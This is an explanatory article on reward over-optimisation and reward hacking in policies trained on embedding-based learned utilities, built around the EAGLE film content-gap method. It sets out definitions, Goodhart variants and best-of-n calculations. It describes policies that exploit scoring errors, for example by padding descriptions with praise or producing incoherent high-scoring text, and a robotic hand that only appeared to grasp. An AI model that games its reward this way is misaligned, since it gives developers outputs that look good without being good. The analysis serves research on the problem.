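# Reward over-optimisation when a policy is trained on a learned utility over embeddings

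## Training a policy on a score computed from embeddings

Reward over-optimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a model to raise a score that stands in for something harder to measure. Early in training, the two usually improve together. Later, the score may keep rising while the thing it stands for gets worse, because the model has learned to produce outputs on which the score is wrong. Much of the research on the effect concerns chatbots, whose developers fit a reward model to human judgements of which answer is better and then train the chatbot to raise that model's score.

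The same problem can arise when the score comes from an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents an item or a user. For example, a language model writes a description of a film that nobody has made. A second model, the encoder, maps the description to an embedding, and a formula turns the embedding into a single number, the learned utility, which serves as the reward. This number should reflect the film's true value, meaning how much people would want the film if it existed, but nobody can check that during training because nobody can watch the film.

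The central example is EAGLE (embedding-aligned guided language), which Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind introduced in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models* (2024). They tried it on film ratings and Amazon product reviews. The film version is easier to follow.

### Films and viewers as vectors

The ratings come from MovieLens, a film recommendation service. The research group GroupLens (2019) published the MovieLens 25M dataset, which holds 25,000,095 ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users, collected between January 1995 and November 2019. Every user in the dataset had rated at least 20 films. A table with one row per user and one column per film would have about ten billion cells, and the ratings would fill roughly one cell in 400.

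Matrix factorisation, described in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), is a common way to predict the missing ratings. It gives every user and every film a vector of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 entries. The predicted rating is the dot product of the user's vector and the film's vector, which is calculated by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products. The predicted rating is high when the two vectors point in the same direction.

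An algorithm chooses the vectors to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, counting only the ratings that exist, plus a penalty on long vectors that keeps the model from fitting noise. Solving for both sets of vectors at once is difficult, but when the film vectors are held fixed, finding the user vectors is an ordinary least-squares problem, and vice versa. The algorithm can therefore alternate between the two until the error stops falling. EAGLE's embeddings come from a weighted version of this procedure.

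Nobody decides in advance what the entries of a vector mean. When Koren and colleagues factorised the ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public competition in rating prediction, the first axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror (*Freddy vs. Jason*) to serious films with strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*). The second ran from mainstream formula (*Armageddon*) to quirky independent cinema (*Punch-Drunk Love*). Other axes may have no meaning that a person would recognise. The calculation doesn't use plot, cast or genre, so two films that differ in all three can still be close together if the same people like them. An embedding fitted only to what users rated or chose is a behavioural embedding, and EAGLE uses this kind for both films and users.

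Methods of this type can't compute a vector for a new film because it has no ratings, which is known as the cold-start problem. In an ordinary recommender, the problem fades as people watch and rate the film, but a film that does not exist never gets any ratings.

### The encoder

EAGLE's way round this is to predict the vector from text. Tennenholtz and colleagues first had Gemini Ultra, a large Google language model, write a description of each film in a fixed format: a plot, five reasons someone might like the film and five reasons someone might dislike it. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Gemini Nano-2 (3.25 billion parameters), to take in a description and put out the film's behavioural embedding. If x is a film's description, z its behavioural embedding and E(x) the encoder's output, training minimises

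‖E(x) − z‖², summed over the films in the training data.

This is squared-error regression in which the fitted function is a language model. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that the encoder generalises well to film descriptions in a test set.

The encoder reads a one-page description of a film, written by another language model, and has to infer how thousands of MovieLens users scored the film. Those users were reacting to performances, marketing, sequels, nostalgia and anything else that influenced them at the time, and the encoder can use these influences only to the extent that the description reflects them.

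### What the score rewards

EAGLE's purpose is to find content gaps. A content gap is an item that does not exist, differs from the items that do, and would be valuable to people if someone made it. A streaming service or a video platform could pass descriptions of such items on to the people who make things. In its general form the utility that Tennenholtz and colleagues propose adds up the benefit to every user, the benefit to every creator, and a term for distance from existing content. For the experiments they cut this down. They left creators out, took one user at a time, and searched only in the neighbourhood of one existing film, the anchor. The utility of a candidate film with embedding z is then

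U(z) = u · z + λ (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where u is the user's embedding and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the straight-line distances from z to the three existing films nearest to it. The first part is just the predicted rating. The second part is the novelty term. Without it the search could return a near-copy of a film that the user already likes. The positive constant λ sets how much predicted rating a unit of distance is worth.

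As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two entries, with the user at (1, 0.5) and the candidate film at (3, 2). The predicted rating is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Suppose also that four films exist, at (3, 1), (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 6). Their distances from the candidate are 1, 2, 3 and 5. Only the nearest three count, so the distances sum to 6. With λ = 0.1, the utility is 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6, and most of it comes from the predicted rating. With λ = 1, the utility is 4 + 1 × 6 = 10, and more than half of it comes from novelty.

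The formula uses the text of a description only through z, the vector the encoder produces from it, so neither the dot product nor the distances can correct for anything the encoder got wrong or left out.

### Five edits and a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible choice. EAGLE's policy, which the paper calls the "agent", is another fine-tuned copy of Gemini Nano-2. It writes requests for changes to films rather than writing the films itself.

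Each round starts with the description of a real film. The policy reads this description and a written profile of the user's tastes, then requests one change, such as adding a subplot or deepening a villain. A second language model rewrites the film accordingly. Most of the training runs used Gemini Pro for the rewriting, and the tests used Gemini Ultra. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this model, which stays fixed throughout, the environment, because it has the same role for the policy as a maze or board game in other reinforcement learning work. It is prompted to write a plot that is notably different from the original and in keeping with the requested change, along with new lists of reasons to like and dislike the result. The policy then receives the new description and requests another change. The policy is rewarded only after the fifth change, when the encoder embeds the final text and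 the formula scores it.

The score uses the user's embedding u, while the policy works from a text profile that Gemini Ultra wrote from the user's ratings. If the two disagreed, the policy would be working from a poor description of the user. Tennenholtz and colleagues checked this by training a separate encoder to map profiles to user embeddings. On users it had not been trained on, the encoder's average error was smaller than the average distance between nearest neighbours in the data, so the profiles seem to contain most of the information the policy needs.

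In one worked example, five modest-looking requests turned a description of *Forrest Gump* into a description of a thriller about a traumatised special-forces veteran, titled *Unleashed: The Betrayal Within*. The user liked big-budget science fiction and action. The policy first asked for a more hopeful ending, then for more humour, then for a marketing campaign built on action and adventure. The fourth request was for a twist in which one of "Jack's former comrades" turns out to be a traitor. *Forrest Gump* has no Jack with comrades, so the rewriting model had evidently replaced the story by then. The fifth request was to examine the consequences of violence.

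### Policy gradients, the reference policy and the KL penalty

The reward is a single number, and it arrives only after the fifth edit. Policy-gradient methods can learn from so little by sampling. The policy produces edits partly at random, the loop runs to the end, and the algorithm compares the resulting utility with a baseline, a second learned estimate of how well things usually turn out from that starting point. If the utility beat the baseline, the algorithm makes the edits it has just sampled more probable. If the utility fell short, it makes them less probable. EAGLE uses REINFORCE, a basic member of this family, in which each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

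(U − b) ∇ log π(a)

where b is the baseline, a the sampled edit and π(a) the probability that the policy gave it. Tennenholtz and colleagues ran 30,000 such training steps, which took five to seven days for each version of the policy.

The update uses the value of U but no information about why U is high. It therefore reinforces two edits equally if they raise U by the same amount, even if one makes the film more appealing and the other only shifts the encoder's output toward a higher score.

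Training does not begin from a blank model. For each film Gemini Ultra wrote 100 candidate edits, half of them generic and half tailored to the profile of a user drawn at random from the dataset. Tennenholtz and colleagues then taught Gemini Nano-2 to imitate a selection of these, and the result is the reference policy, the starting model that the trained policy is supposed to stay close to. They tried three selections:

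- all 100 edits, equally weighted;
- only the edit whose immediate result scored best;
- ten edits chosen by a G-optimal design, a technique from the statistics of experiments that looks for a set of trials covering the possible directions well.

For the last of these, they embedded the result of every edit, drew ten edits at random, and tested whether any of the 100 results pointed strongly in a direction that the ten covered poorly. If so, they drew another ten. For most films, at most ten draws were enough. Two of the three selections therefore depend on the encoder before reinforcement learning begins, so these reference policies are not fully independent of the score they are meant to restrain.

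What holds the policy near its starting point is a penalty on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the reference policy's. For a given film it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

with the sum running over all possible edits a. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly. Suppose there were only two possible edits, the reference policy chose each half the time, and the trained policy had come to choose the first 90% of the time. The divergence would be 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The penalty becomes very large when the policy often makes a request that the reference policy would almost never make.

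Put together, training looks for the policy that maximises

expected U(E(x)) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is now the final description and α, which Tennenholtz and colleagues set to 0.1, fixes the price of moving away. (The paper prints this as a loss with a minus sign before the penalty, which only makes sense as a quantity to be made large.) In the two-edit example, the shift from 50% to 90% would have to bring in about 0.037 of extra utility to pay for itself.

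This KL penalty compares distributions over edit requests, but the frozen model writes the description. As the *Forrest Gump* case illustrates, it may write a great deal in response to a short request. The penalty does not measure how far the finished description is from the films used to fit the encoder, and experiments are needed to show how much protection a penalty of this kind can give.

### Searching among vectors or among texts

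In this design, one model requests edits from another because an earlier, more direct design had problems. Since the utility is a function of vectors, the direct approach is to find the vector with the highest utility and then work out what film it describes, which requires a decoder, a model that turns an embedding into text. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) had built such a decoder, the embedding language model (ELM), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*.

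ELM adds a small network, the adapter, to a language model. The adapter converts an embedding into the same format as the model's word vectors, so a prompt can contain a film's embedding where its title would go. The adapter was trained first, with the language model frozen, and then both were trained together. This order was essential for the training to converge. For films, the training covered 24 tasks, including summarising the plot, writing reviews and comparing two films. A larger model generated the target answers from the films' titles, while ELM received embeddings in their place. After training, a user could give ELM a vector that matches no film and ask for the plot.

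To find a content gap with ELM, one would search for the vector z that maximises U and decode it. The search takes little compute because it involves no text, and in principle it can reach any point in the space. But the embeddings of real films occupy a region of unknown shape, probably curved and complicated, and nothing keeps the search inside it. With the utility given above, the search would never stop, because the predicted rating and the distances both grow without limit as z moves outwards in the direction of u. In their comparison with EAGLE, Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore looked for a good point near the embedding of an existing film.

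Even nearby points can be hard to decode, because the decoder has learned only from films that exist. Tennenholtz and colleagues saw signs of this in their 2023 experiments, when they embedded ELM's output again and measured how close it came to the vector they had put in. When they blended the embeddings of two films, agreement was high but tended to be lower for blends farther from both. When they pushed a film along a direction that stood for an attribute such as "funny", agreement generally fell the further they pushed. Those were semantic embeddings, computed from plot descriptions and reviews. A behavioural embedding holds only what can be inferred from ratings, which gives a decoder less information for producing a plot.

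One partial remedy is to restrict the search to small balls around the embeddings of existing films, which is safer but limits how new the result can be. Another is to estimate the shape of the region from a generative model and measure distances along it. This requires calculating how the decoder's output changes with every small change in its input, which takes a lot of compute when the decoder is a large language model.

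EAGLE avoids the decoder by searching among texts. A capable language model writes each candidate description, and the encoder then maps it to a vector. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that this ensures what they call realizability "by construction". If the rewriting model produces descriptions of feasible films, every vector the search visits corresponds to a feasible film. They add that training an encoder is often much easier than training a decoder, which seems right here, since compressing a page of text into a short vector is a simpler task than writing a page of text from one.

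Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE's search has limited coverage, because it can reach only the points that a sequence of edits leads to. Some directions in the embedding space may be impossible to express as a request in words, and the pool of candidate edits may favour certain kinds of change. A large pool and the G-optimal design help, but they don't guarantee that the search can reach every part of the space. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that combining ELM and EAGLE might work better than using either alone.

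Even if the argument for realizability is right, and every vector that EAGLE scores belongs to a sensible description of a film that someone could make, the vector may be wrong. The utility should be computed from the embedding the film would have if people watched and rated it, but EAGLE uses the encoder's estimate from the text. The difference between the two is the encoder error. Anyone with the data can compute this error for an existing film with plenty of ratings, but a film that does not exist has no ratings to compare with. Training favours the descriptions that the encoder places where the score is high, and searching in text does not show whether people would want those films or the encoder has misplaced their descriptions.

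## What counts as over-optimisation, and where the score can be wrong

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true reward. For EAGLE, this would be the stage of training when the learned utility keeps rising but people would want the resulting films less.

Suppose developers saved four versions of the policy during training, and people could somehow watch the films that each version led to. With invented figures, the averages might be:

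| Saved version | Learned utility | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Over-optimisation begins somewhere after version 2. Version 3 still leads to better films than the reference policy, so an over-optimised policy can still be better than the one it started from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports curves with this rise and fall in language models. Over-optimisation is a trend in averages, so it can't be seen in a single film.

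### Harmless gaps and ordinary overfitting

The learned utility in the table is higher than the true value throughout, even while training is going well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when such a gap matters by splitting a judge's score for a response into the response's real quality, an offset shared by every response to that prompt, and an error that varies from response to response. The offset inflates the score but doesn't change which response scores highest. If EAGLE's score were half a point too high for every film, the policy would learn the same edits, because the baseline in the training update would also settle half a point higher. An error that depends on the description is more serious because it can give the worse of two films the higher score.

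The gap between learned utility and true value can widen without doing harm. If the learned utility rose by 0.5 and the true value by 0.2, the developers would overestimate the new films but still be right to prefer them.

A model overfits when its performance on the data it was fitted to does not carry over to new data of the same kind. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The measure is performance on a finite sample, while the goal includes performance on data outside that sample. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the same view.

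Testing on unseen films can reveal overfitting, but it can miss over-optimisation. If EAGLE's encoder had overfitted, it would do worse on real films kept out of its training data, and Tennenholtz and colleagues reported good results on such films. But those were ordinary films, not selected for high scores, so the test gives little information about the encoder's accuracy on the descriptions that a trained policy produces. The policy can overfit too, by learning edits that work only on the films it started from in training. Testing it on new starting films would reveal this but not over-optimisation, because the same encoder would score the results.

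### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward in ways the designer would not endorse. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes it as exploiting flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in the reward. Aouad and colleagues treat reward hacking and over-optimisation as the same thing, while Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of reward models as a special case of reward hacking. Separating the two is useful because a policy can learn a trick that raises the score without making the films worse. Films can also get worse without anything a designer would call a trick.

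The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the average learned utility of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its average true value. The two measures are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The learned utility and the true value count as a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second, even if training would never make that change.

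Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the score while reducing the number of rooms cleaned. A score that counts only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its score rises from 0 to 1, but the number of clean rooms falls from two to one.

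So a simplified score can be safe when the robot must pick a fixed set of rooms, but it almost never is when policies can randomise. Suppose one policy is best on both learned utility and true value, scoring 1 on each, and another is worst on both, scoring 0. A policy that tosses a coin to choose which of the two to follow averages 0.5 on both measures. If some other policy averages 0.6 on learned utility and 0.4 on true value, switching to it from the coin-tosser raises learned utility and lowers true value, so the pair of measures is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, two measures are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The same holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered.

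EAGLE's learned utility surely fails this test, as would nearly any learned reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable score does not always lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it can't be used to predict what will happen in a particular training run.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that designers choose a score because it seems to track the goal on familiar behaviour. It therefore requires the score and the true reward to be positively correlated over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. In EAGLE, the natural base policy is the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the score earns less true reward than the base policy. In the table above, version 4 meets this condition and version 3 does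 not, although both are over-optimised.

The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never sensible. Training a policy on the negative of the true reward would give terrible results, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that hacking. The threshold excludes results that are merely mediocre. One of their examples of hacking is a traffic simulator in which average speed stands in for short journey times. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but self-driving cars optimised for speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

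*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and the definition is probably closer to what people worry about in practice. It still allows the score to be arbitrarily wrong about films that the reference policy almost never leads to. It also misses some behaviour a designer would object to. A policy that improved plots but stuffed the descriptions with flattery might still do better than the reference policy, in which case it would not count as hacking.

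### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

These definitions identify a bad result but not its causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the causes into four kinds, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the score equals the true value plus a random error, choosing the film with the highest score also selects for a large positive error. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1, and the error averages zero. By a formula from Gao and colleagues, a film that scores 2 points above average will then be, on average, 2 × 3/(3 + 1) = 1.5 points better than average. The film's value falls short of its score, but films with higher scores are still better on average, so this kind of noise cannot produce over-optimisation. That conclusion depends on the distributions.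 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if very large errors are common enough relative to very large true values, score and value can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind is only the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, and irrelevant to a law about things going unexpectedly wrong.

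In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the earlier relationship between the score and true value no longer holds. Suppose thrillers with two plot twists get better ratings than thrillers with none. An encoder fitted to those ratings might place a description with twelve twists higher still, although nobody could follow the film, because it has learned too simple a rule from a narrow range of films. The underlying relationship can also change. For example, longer films might get better ratings up to about three hours, after which audiences stop coming. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason true value fell in their experiments.

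Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by changing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Studios give the large budgets that huge battle scenes need to directors with good records, so films with these scenes may have better ratings than most. If the policy requests a huge battle scene, the predicted rating may go up, but the film won't gain the skilled director who was responsible for the better ratings.

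Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. A studio that knew how a platform scored proposals could pay people to rate a certain type of film highly, so that its next project appeared to fill a content gap. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the incentive itself creates the conflict, as in the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. By that standard, a policy rewarded for its score might qualify. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates the measure, which they thought their models were too weak to do. EAGLE's training reinforces whatever edits happened to score well, so the policy can raise its score without such a strategy.

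### The chain of stand-ins

The learned utility depends on five substitutions, and only one of them is the encoder's job.

EAGLE scores a description of a film rather than the film itself. Two directors could make a very good film and a very bad one from the same description, and the two films would have different embeddings. An encoder trained with squared error can at best predict the average embedding of such films.

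MovieLens ratings stand in for users' preferences, but users had mostly chosen to watch the films they rated. Some of the ratings date from the 1990s, and tastes may have changed since. The scale also stops at five stars, so a five-star film is treated as the best possible for the user, which Tennenholtz and colleagues note may be wrong. Gao and colleagues point to a similar weakness in human judgements of text, where labellers may pick an answer that only appears to match what they want. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own experiments do not cover this problem, because a large reward model replaced the human labellers.

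The behavioural embedding then replaces the ratings with a compressed summary that reproduces them only approximately. For a film with few ratings, the penalty on long vectors strongly affects the film's embedding.

Next, the encoder's output replaces the behavioural embedding, which introduces the encoder error. If someone later made a film from the description, this error would include the encoder's avoidable mistakes and whatever the description left open.

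Finally, the formula is used as a proxy for welfare. It leaves out creators and all users but one, and it rewards distance from existing films whether or not that user enjoys novelty.

Over-optimisation would be possible even with a perfect encoder, meaning one that always returned the average embedding that films made from the text would receive. Such an encoder would make no avoidable mistakes, but other problems would remain: the description does not determine the film's quality, the ratings are old, the vector is a compression, and the formula ignores creators. If the formula rewarded distance too much, for example, training could produce ever stranger films that fewer people wanted.

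### Four test cases

Suppose the policy leaves the plot alone and requests more praise in the "reasons to like", such as "an unforgettable masterpiece". The film hasn't changed, so a perfect encoder would give it the same embedding. If the score rises, the cause is encoder error, probably of the causal kind, because enthusiastic lists tend to accompany good films without making them good. This is reward hacking, and it is also over-optimisation if the films become worse on average than they were before. That could happen because the policy has only five edits, and each one it uses on praise is one it can't use to improve the plot.

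An incoherent text can also score high, such as a description in which characters vanish and the second half belongs to another story. The first link fails because the text does not describe a film anyone could make. EAGLE's argument for realizability assumes that the rewriting model never produces such a text. The encoder fails too, since it returns a vector for any input, even one that has no correct vector. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the equivalent in chatbots, which eventually produce nonsense if developers optimise a learned reward too far. Incoherent texts that score high are a case of reward hacking. If they become more common as training continues, they are also a case of over-optimisation, because they replace descriptions of films that someone might have wanted.

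A coherent film that the user would dislike is harder to diagnose. The encoder may have placed the description among films the user loves, the user's old ratings may be a poor guide to present taste, or the novelty term may have outweighed a low predicted rating. With λ = 1, a film can lose three points of predicted rating and still score higher overall if its distances to the three nearest films grow by more than three in total. Asking what a perfect encoder would have returned separates the first explanation from the other two. Any imperfect score will sometimes be high for a film the user dislikes, so one such film is neither reward hacking nor over-optimisation. If training makes these films more common and the average true value falls, that is over-optimisation. It is arguably still not reward hacking in the everyday sense, because the policy has proposed sensible and unusual films,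 as the designer wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues would count it as hacking once the average true value dropped below the reference policy's.

The remaining case is a strange film that the user would love and the encoder underrates. This encoder error is normally neither reward hacking nor over-optimisation, because the policy gets a low score for proposing the film, but it makes the search miss a content gap. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, an underrated film can make the pair of learned utility and true value hackable, just as an overrated one can, and they consider this symmetry the main problem with the definition's strictness. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, however much its score undervalues doing so. They make an exception for good behaviour simple enough to appear early in training. If the reference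 policy already proposed strange films that people loved, the score might look trustworthy at first. Further training would then make those films rarer, and the true value could fall while the learned utility rose, even if the encoder had not overrated any film.

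## How optimisation finds the encoder's errors

A policy that repeats whatever scored well will come to favour the encoder's errors, and the harm depends on where those errors are. Random errors only make the new films worse than their scores suggest, but the films' true value can collapse if the errors are concentrated on bad films.

### Picking the highest score

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. It involves no training, so its effect is easier to calculate.

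Suppose that each film's score S is the sum of its true value V and an error X, all measured from their averages. Suppose also that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances v and e. To find the average true value of films with a given score, choose a number k that makes V − kS uncorrelated with S. The covariance of V with S is v, because the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of S is v + e. The covariance of V − kS with S is therefore v − k(v + e), which is zero when k = v/(v + e). These two quantities are jointly normal, and for such quantities zero correlation implies independence. So V − kS averages zero at every score, and

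E[V | S = s] = s × v/(v + e).

This formula, from Gao and colleagues, is behind the earlier example of regressional Goodhart. The remaining share of the score, e/(v + e), is error. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is error. If both are 1, the best of 10 films has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true value of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 has an expected score of 4.6 and an expected true value of 2.3. Developers who trusted the score would expect twice the improvement they got, but searching more films would still give them better ones.

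Some encoder errors depend on true value. Even a perfect encoder will be wrong about any particular film, but its predicted rating is already the average over all the films people could make from the text, so choosing the highest prediction doesn't inflate it. The inflation comes from avoidable errors, such as those from fitting an encoder to a limited number of noisy ratings.

Limited data also puts a ceiling on what selection can achieve. In a model by Aouad and colleagues, the possible responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. Developers learn about the rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the reference policy carries no information about the rewards, the average gain over it is at most

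σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy. This holds however the developers use the comparisons. With p = 1, the data term limits the gain to about 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law on language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges, and it fitted the results closely. The exact ceiling doesn't apply to EAGLE, because the theoretical model assumes that the reward of one response gives no information about any other, whereas an encoder is useful only because ratings of existing films give information about new ones. The formula also limits the gain but doesn't predict a fall.

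### Errors far from the training data

With independent normal errors, more selection never lowers the true value. It can do so only if the largest overestimates belong to bad films, a pattern that extremal Goodhart tends to produce. Suppose thrillers with zero, one and two plot twists average 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 stars. A straight line fits these averages exactly, but it predicts 7.8 stars for the earlier example of a thriller with twelve twists, on a scale that stops at five.

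Extrapolation can also make scores too low, but training leads the policy away from outputs with such scores. EAGLE's novelty term adds to the problem by rewarding distance from existing films.

An artificial case shows how quickly the true value can fall. In this case, 99% of a reference policy's outputs get a score equal to their true value, and these values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1%, which represent descriptions far outside the encoder's training data, have a true value of −1 but get a score of 5.

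The best of n samples is an accurately scored output only if none of the n is flawed, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. In that case its expected value is m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Otherwise a flawed output wins, because an ordinary output almost never scores above 5. So

expected true value = 0.99ⁿ × m(n) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

expected score = 0.99ⁿ × m(n) + 5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

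For n = 100, the chance of avoiding every flawed output is 0.366 and m(n) is 2.51, so the expected true value is 0.366 × 2.51 − 0.634, or about 0.3.

| Samples (n) | Chance that a flawed output wins | Expected score | Expected true value | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.1 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | −1.0 | 5.9 |

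The expected score rises throughout, but the true value peaks at about 1.36, when n is 16 or 17. By about 130 samples, the result is worse than a single random draw, which is where Laidlaw and colleagues would start to call it reward hacking.

Ordinary checks could easily miss the encoder's errors. Across the reference policy's outputs, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.85, so the score looks like a good proxy. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain no flawed ones 37% of the time.

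The last column of the table uses a common formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. In one of their examples, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

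The formula also overstates the divergence in the artificial case at n = 1,000. Nearly every winner is a flawed output, so if ties are broken at random, the procedure amounts to drawing at random from the flawed 1%. This makes those outputs about a hundred times more likely, so the divergence is about log 100, or 4.6, whereas the formula gives 5.9.

### Changes that do not reach the embedding

An encoder compresses its input, so different inputs can share an embedding. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) constructed texts that language models rated as similar although their meanings were unrelated.

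Suppose an encoder turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₁ + x₂, x₃). Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves the embedding unchanged, so a score computed from the embedding doesn't change either, even if the difference between x₁ and x₂ matters a great deal to people.

Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, state a general version for image encoders. The Jacobian of an encoder is a table of rates of change, showing how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each number in the input. Its null space consists of the directions in which the input can change while all the resulting changes in the embedding cancel. If v is such a direction, I the input and R a reward computed from the embedding, then

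R(I + εv) = R(I) + o(ε)

where o(ε) is a remainder that shrinks faster than the step size ε. In other words, the reward ignores the change to first order. The proposition requires that both the encoder and the formula for the reward are smooth. If the input has D numbers and the embedding has d, the null space has at least D − d dimensions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, so with an embedding of 1,000 entries the null space would have at least 785,432 dimensions.

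The proposition understates the problem in one respect. Any single smooth score has only one gradient, so it is flat to first order in at least D − 1 of the D dimensions. A better formula can't fix this for changes in the null space, because no smooth function of the same embedding responds to them to first order. The proposition doesn't apply directly to EAGLE's descriptions, because words are discrete and text therefore has no derivatives. The nearest equivalent is a pair of descriptions that the encoder maps to the same vector although people would much prefer one of the films.

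Moving along a flat direction does not change the score, so training does not reward it. The policy may still drift that way through random variation, or because the updates that raise the score also change other features of the output. The null space therefore explains why the score does not prevent some kinds of damage, but the damage must have another cause.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues saw this kind of damage in image generation. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise over many steps, and their method, ReDiF, trains a student copy of such a model to use fewer steps. In one experiment, the original (teacher) model took 50 steps and the student took five. Both started from the same noise and caption, and the student's reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the two final images.

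Training was planned for 20 epochs. With encoder-based rewards, the average reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17, and afterwards it stayed high or rose again although the images had stopped improving. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one run, which had no KL penalty, to 50 epochs, the images stayed good for a few epochs past the planned end and then got worse. By epoch 35 they contained structured artefacts that the reward didn't penalise. The evidence for this decline is a series of images from one prompt and one random seed.

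Tighkhorshid and colleagues could not use the reward to decide when to stop training, so they monitored the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on separate images. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. They report that over-optimisation came later on much smaller images (64 by 64 pixels), which they attribute to the policy having a smaller space to search.

The results weakly support the idea that adding up rewards from several encoders helps. It should help because the guaranteed blind spot shrinks to the directions that lie in every encoder's null space. On the small images, FID was 18.84 with CLIP (a widely used encoder for images and captions) and 18.60 with CLIP and three other encoders, which is no real difference because the results for each reward varied by roughly two points between runs. On the larger images, the four encoders did about one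 point better, at 26.36 against 27.42. Adding only LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, to CLIP made the small images worse, at 23.21. These figures come from the planned end of training, so they don't show how well each combination withstands longer optimisation.

A reward that compares images pixel by pixel does not use the encoder. It gave an FID of 20.55 on the small images and 29.80 on the large ones. According to Tighkhorshid and colleagues, over-optimisation begins later with this reward because the reward penalises changes in every direction, but learning from it is also slower.

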